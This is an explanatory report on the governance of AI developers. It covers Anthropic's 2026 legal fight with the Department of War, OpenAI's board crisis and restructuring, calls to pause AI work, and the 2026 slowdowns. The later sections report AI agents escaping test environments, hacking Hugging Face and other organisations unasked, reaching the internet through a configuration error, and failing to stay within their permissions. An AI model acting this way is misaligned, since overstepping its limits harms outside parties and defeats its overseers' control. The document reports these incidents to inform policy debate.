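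More than a hundred of Anthropic's customers contacted the company with concerns about the order, and one partner switched from Claude to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government was still negotiating. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Anthropic received the formal notice of its designation the same day.

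### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court on March 9. The dates below come from Lin's order and from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| | California case | Washington, D.C., case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713, part of a 2018 act on federal supply chains |
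| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Interim ruling | March 26: the court blocks the measures | April 8: the court leaves the designation in place |
| Main ruling | August 27: the measures are unlawful | September 25: the designation is lawful, by 2 to 1 |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The main document supporting the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the department had installed it, and the department tested each new model before use. Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before the designation. In her view, Section 3252 covered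 sabotage by an adversary and gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott a company.

The judge rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also made clear that the department could choose another supplier. In an earlier ruling, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she had written that if the department had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude".

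The appeals court in Washington took a broader view of supply chain risk. Section 4713 covers a supplier who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority read to include arranging or controlling the product, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under that reading, Anthropic could be a supply chain risk without having bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim but said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions in the California case.

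The judges in Washington also put more weight on the government's authority in wartime. The United States was fighting Iran when they declined to suspend the designation in April, and they did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a conflict. Anthropic's lawyers object that the majority's reading would let the department designate almost any contractor as a risk. That worry seems reasonable, because every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests and so could fit the court's description without having threatened sabotage.

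The September ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Government lawyers had also accepted in the California case that contractors could use Claude for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

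Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. So at the start of December 2026, Anthropic has a ruling in its favor under one law, while the designation under the other remains in force.

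Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company also refused to let the department use Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than the two restrictions Lin found Anthropic had insisted on. Michael also said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities".

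The government found it hard to do without Anthropic's models. The military kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after the talks collapsed. In April, Anthropic offered agencies its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. This reliance gave Anthropic some leverage, but not enough to make the department accept the two limits.

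The dispute did not ruin Anthropic either. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing on November 19, the largest sum ever raised that way. But Lin had blocked the harshest penalties since March 26, a month after they began, so the listing does not show whether Anthropic would have survived them. A company without the money for a long lawsuit might well have given in.

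### How rivals, staff and customers responded

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's order. The contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's leaders said it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. To enforce these limits, they relied on existing laws and department policies, and on running the models only in the cloud, where OpenAI could monitor them with its own safeguards and staff. Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his employees that later leaked. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, had already accepted the department's terms for classified work.

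Members of the public and OpenAI employees soon criticized the agreement. On March 2, Altman said the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new wording that forbade intentional surveillance of Americans. The change was a real concession, but "intentional" is open to interpretation. For example, analysts might collect Americans' data while pursuing a foreign target, and it is unclear how OpenAI would find out.

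Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to keep the same two limits as Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement with the department. Employees of both companies also supported Anthropic in court. Lin cited a brief by 38 people working in AI as evidence that the penalties would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. The government did not dispute the evidence on that point, and the brief was only one part of it, so the brief probably did not decide the case. But it let these employees put their views before a judge without first persuading their employers.

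Customers also responded quickly. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before. US downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. These are one-day changes, and OpenAI had recently reported 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of lasting damage to the company's business. They may have encouraged Altman to revise the agreement two days later, but the complaints from staff and in the press came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

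The three links worked differently than they had in the Google case. Anthropic's leaders chose to refuse, so its employees did not have to win them over. At the second link, the refusal did not change the department's policy, but criticism of OpenAI produced new contract terms. The third link is hard to assess, because the department's other suppliers accepted "lawful use" contracts and outsiders cannot see how the department uses their models on classified systems. On May 1, the department announced agreements to run AI from several companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, on its classified networks. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department had "many other vendors to choose from".

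### Whether engineers still have leverage

The best AI researchers are probably even harder to replace than they were in 2018. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A company willing to pay that much for one person has good reason to listen when several threaten to leave. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back, and he returned within days.

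Most employees have less leverage than these researchers. Large technology companies have laid off tens of thousands of people since 2022, so an engineer who quits can no longer count on an equally good job elsewhere. AI also writes much of the code at frontier developers, which makes an ordinary programmer easier to replace. AI may not yet be able to replace the researchers who decide which experiments to run. So fewer people than in 2018 may be able to slow a project by refusing to work on it, and they may have more to lose, since many of them own valuable shares in their company.

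Companies have also become more willing to fire protesters. In April 2024, Google fired 28 employees after sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. The organizers later said the total was about 50. Google kept the contract. The company said it fired people for disrupting its offices. That is different from signing a letter, but the firings may still have made other employees more cautious.

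Staff protests can still contribute to a change. Microsoft employees had campaigned against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them. Then, in August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, after an investigation, Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its services. The reporting gave the company a specific violation of its terms to act on, which the protests alone had not done. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon, so the recordings may have gone to a rival.

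The April 2026 letter from Google employees is the closest recent comparison with the protest against Project Maven, and it did not stop the classified agreement. But only about 600 of the company's more than 180,000 employees signed it, less than a tenth of the share who signed in 2018. We can't conclude from its failure that a letter with 9,000 signatures, the same share as in 2018, would also have failed.

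Companies also stand to lose more money now if they give way to staff. Project Maven was a small contract, and the government did not punish Google for leaving it. In 2026, the department was offering AI companies far more money, and executives had seen what happened to Anthropic. An executive considering limits on military work now has to weigh employees' anger against the possible loss of federal customers. This may be the most important change since 2018, because it affects even companies whose engineers are as scarce as ever.

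### Who should decide on defense

Many people think that neither companies nor their employees should decide what the military does with AI. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. The 4,000 people who signed the Google letter did not represent the country, or even most of the company. If each supplier could set its own conditions, defense policy would depend partly on the views of a few executives, some of whom might refuse to support a war that most citizens considered just.

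There is also the practical objection that soldiers need to know in advance that their equipment will work. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, argued that a supplier creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of an essential tool. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company to get permission for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could hardly do that during an attack. Apart from Michael's account, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in military operations.

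Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. They still disagree about whether a supplier can sell its product to the military while forbidding some lawful uses. The department's simplest remedy is to buy from someone else, which it could already do. A refusal to sell limits the military only when no other supplier will do the work. The objection from democracy is therefore stronger when all suppliers refuse together, which is also when a refusal would be most effective.

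The "all lawful uses" standard also leaves many decisions to the executive branch. Officials interpret the law themselves, often in secret, and the department can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, elected representatives would have made the decision. The limits would also apply to every supplier, so the department could not avoid them by switching to a rival, as it did after Google left Project Maven.

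## Who controls OpenAI: the 2023 dismissal and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Unlike Google's protesters, the nonprofit's board could legally dismiss the chief executive or stop a project. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more success in 2025, when they could insist on conditions because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring.

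### A nonprofit in charge of a company

By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019), so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

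The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University.

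### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members in November 2023, because three others had left that year and nobody had replaced them. Altman and Brockman were two of the six. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

On Friday, November 17, those four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers.

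On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was due to a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or problems with finances or safety. Investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Over the weekend, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic but did not agree to one.

Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

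On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and he agreed to an outside investigation. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat.

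### Why the directors acted

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had lost trust in Altman, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or finances had not caused the dismissal. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. Altman then rejoined the board.

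Toner gave a more critical account on a podcast that May. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved.

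According to all these accounts, the directors no longer trusted Altman. The accounts do not support the popular theory that the board had discovered a dangerous breakthrough. But trust mattered partly for safety reasons, since directors who get unreliable information can't judge whether a company is being careful.

### Why the legal power was not enough

The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but it could not stop employees from leaving. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to much of its technology, and was ready to hire its staff. If the employees had left, the nonprofit would have kept control of a nearly empty company while the same people did much the same work at Microsoft. As in other cases of substitution, the dismissal would have done little to slow the work.

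The directors had a fairly good legal defense, but it gave the employees no reason to stay. According to the staff letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, reportedly told Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for the dismissal. But Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that her duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders.

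It is hard to know how many employees would really have left. Signing the letter was easy, and refusing may have been awkward once most colleagues had signed. Employees were also about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the crisis put that sale at risk. This gave them a financial reason to want Altman back, since a job at Microsoft might not have made up for losing the sale.

The directors also weakened their position by not explaining their decision. Sutskever's memo stayed private, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a one-sentence accusation. Some might have supported the board if they had seen the evidence. Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in The Economist in 2024 that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives and that governments would have to step in.

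### The plan to end nonprofit control

News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit. That December, OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would own a minority stake and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

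OpenAI defended the restructuring on financial grounds. Investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on profits, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* quotes the company's claim that a successful business would leave the nonprofit "well funded". In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, but the total could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year.

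Members of the public usually have no right to sue a charity for abandoning its purpose, so the attorney general, a state's chief law officer, does it for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on October 9, 2024. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charitable assets held in his state and was already investigating.

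In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked both officials to block the plan. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, rather than to build it, so the directors would breach their duty if they gave up control over how the company developed AGI. A coalition of California nonprofits called EyesOnOpenAI made similar demands.

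On May 5, OpenAI (2025) dropped the most disputed part of the plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation. The company said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

### The terms of October 2025

On October 27 and 28, both attorneys general agreed not to object, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a new company, OpenAI Group. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

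| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors and has a veto on safety and security |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | Balanced against each other | Mission alone on safety and security, balanced elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a right to more shares |

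Microsoft received a 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025). That access now includes AGI models, which Microsoft's earlier rights excluded.

The most important condition lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require precautions or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

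### How far outsiders changed the result

OpenAI presents the outcome as its own choice, made after listening to others, and claims it maintains "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" (OpenAI). Jennings says she and Bonta prompted the company to change its plan. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the two officials won, and calls the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charity's mission.

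The change in May may also have been a defense against a takeover. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. The company's leaders so had their own reason to let the nonprofit choose directors. But a takeover defense does not explain why those directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety, or why OpenAI must report to state officials. The May announcement still described a company that would weigh both shareholders and the mission. The stricter safety rule came after the campaigners had written again to complain that it was missing and the attorneys general had negotiated for several more months.

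The attorneys general probably made the largest difference. Their reviews began at least six months before the open letter appeared, so the letter could not have prompted them. But the campaigners supplied legal arguments and made it harder for either official to approve the plan quietly. In January 2024, months before the plan became public, the consumer group Public Citizen had asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status.

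Bonta and Jennings could hold out in a way that the 2023 board could not, because OpenAI could not choose a different attorney general, while employees and investors had somewhere else to go when the board acted. Restructuring without the two officials' consent would have risked a lawsuit that might undo the deal, and few investors would want shares under that threat. With SoftBank's deadline approaching, delay cost OpenAI money but did the officials very little harm.

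Only part of the increase in the value of the nonprofit's stake came from its larger share of the company. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by October 2025, so a 9–19% stake would have been worth $45–95 billion. The larger share added the remaining $35–85 billion, bringing the total to $130 billion. In return, the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if AGI proved as profitable as OpenAI hoped.

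The campaign also had little effect on the speed of AI development. The restructuring let OpenAI raise more money, and the conditions did not bind its rivals. Outsiders preserved a way to stop the company, but somebody would still have to use it.

### Which terms bind

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract that either side can enforce in a San Francisco court and neither can end alone. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or to a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at OpenAI's expense. It would be easy to tell whether OpenAI had kept these promises, but an attorney general who objected to the change would still have to persuade a judge to stop it.

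The duty to put safety before profit is harder to enforce because mostly the same people run the foundation and the company. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review written a year after the agreement. The two exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second separate director. Directors on both boards are supposed to consider only the mission on safety questions, but weigh shareholders' interests on everything else. The foundation also gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to prefer speed.

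Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board did try, but its failure mostly supports his view. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. If every share is voted and the foundation still holds 26%, removing a director over its opposition would require about nine-tenths of the other shares. That protection weakens as OpenAI issues new shares.

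In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. The company must publish the Charter, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so probably no one could enforce it.

### Lawsuits and a possible stock-market listing

Musk's lawsuit tried to undo the restructuring and remove Altman. A judge dismissed it in May 2026 after a jury found that Musk had sued too late (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), so the case did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. OpenAI took its first formal step toward a stock-market listing on June 8, then delayed its plans. In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026). A listing would not require notice under the California agreement unless it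 changed control of the company or the foundation's special rights.

The agreement's hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The safety committee can review how OpenAI develops and releases models. But its clearest power is to halt a release, which could not have prevented an attack by models still in testing.

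State officials responded with the powers they have over any business. Fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Delaware served a subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta sued on November 16, asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

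Bonta alleges in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If so, its 2025 promise to keep his office informed about its operations has had little effect. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

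California also has a financial interest in OpenAI's success. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The concessions Bonta announced in 2025 included OpenAI staying in the state. He has still sued the company, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply whether or not a company was once a charity, so a state could bring a similar case against Anthropic or Google.

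## Calls to stop and the slowdowns of 2026

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could make OpenAI wait because the company needed their consent. Most people who asked AI companies to stop building more capable models had no such consent to withhold, and the companies kept building them for three years. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work. Accidents with their own AI systems explain this better than outside appeals do, although several causes overlapped.

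### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signers asked all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

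No company agreed to pause. During those six months, Google released PaLM 2 and said it was training a more powerful model called Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 within the six months. But models of that size took many months to build, so the letter probably had little effect on this.

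Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. Studying their risks then, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about technical research, but the signers also wanted to use the time to agree on shared safety rules and outside audits, which did not depend on how capable the models were. Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of AI capability, and that an international agency could inspect them. Neither the limit nor the agency existed when the companies returned to the idea in 2026.

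The institute tried again on October 22, 2025, this time with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. The first signers included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the number of signers later passed 130,000. Two weeks after the statement came out, Microsoft announced a new team to work on superintelligence.

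The institute also published a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% wanted superhuman AI banned either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof first, who may disagree about how much proof is enough. The institute was also campaigning for the ban, but its result is consistent with Pew's finding that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly.

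### Protests and hunger strikes

Street protests against AI development have mostly been small. In June 2025, about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office with PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands. They accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety information it had promised. That September, Guido Reichstadter went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and asked the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi ended a hunger strike outside DeepMind after about a week for medical reasons. He wanted DeepMind's head, Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if every other major developer did too.

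In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought he would. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike changed Hassabis's mind. DeepMind would not have to do anything until everyone else agreed. Opponents of AI have since gone to court as well, according to a Bulgarian news site that published *Страх от загуба на контрол*. It reported a lawsuit that seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI.

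The better studies of whether protest works are about other causes. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on April 15, 2009. Rain kept people at home in some places, and one wet day has no other obvious political effect. The researchers therefore compared places where it rained with places where rain was equally likely but did not fall. They estimated that each additional protester produced 7 to 14 more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections.

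Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. Support rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil, which suggests but does not prove that the disruption made the moderate group look better.

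The Tea Party result is not very encouraging for AI protesters, because those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people. Even at 14 votes each, 200 protesters would move only 2,800 votes, and only if a candidate was offering what they wanted. The British result may be more relevant. Demands for a complete stop may have made slower development sound moderate, though this is a guess.

### A dropped pledge and a letter from staff

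In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. It published the policy in September 2023, three days before the six-month pause proposed in the pause letter would have ended. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it was well ahead of its rivals, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which quotes Axios. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told Time that it made little sense to keep such promises alone while competitors raced ahead. Kaplan was making the argument from substitution, although Anthropic had earlier been willing to pause alone.

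By June, Anthropic was looking for a way to slow down jointly with others. It wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test, although nobody had asked them to. The economic damage was small, but Amodei later warned that a more capable group behaving the same way could cause a catastrophe. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests.

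On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to have the means to slow development if it became necessary, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down, as Stan (2026) noted in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

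Unlike the letter that Google's employees wrote about Project Maven, this one had leaders among its signers, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it. The employees who signed were therefore not trying to overrule their managers, and the letter contained no threat to stop work.

### Pauses in August and September

OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. The two-week pause covered training to prepare its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Brockman said it had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. On August 31, Anthropic said it had paused reinforcement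 learning in higher-risk settings for several weeks and stopped its external hacking evaluations. It released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day.

In his first essay on pacing, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

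He proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that outsiders could check its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and also supported giving evaluators access, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

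Eight days later, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and the agents found several weaknesses the company had not known about. The company says it fixed these and resumed work on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

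The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that they had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

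The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

The next day, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies can train new models. But by signing it, several competitors publicly accepted some outside checking, and legislators find it easier to require a practice that several companies already follow.

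### The two essays of November 30

On November 30, Amodei announced another delay. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November and would now wait until January, at least six weeks longer. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights and to improve alignment. Weights are the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy, and alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January.

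Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now restricts the training and use of its most sensitive models to computing clusters with tight access controls. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and held back the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research.

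Amodei also set out five principles for a law on companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or auditors they license would test models, and officials could block the training or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
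- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Safety standards would rise with a model's capability, and officials could stop the training or use of a model that did not meet them.

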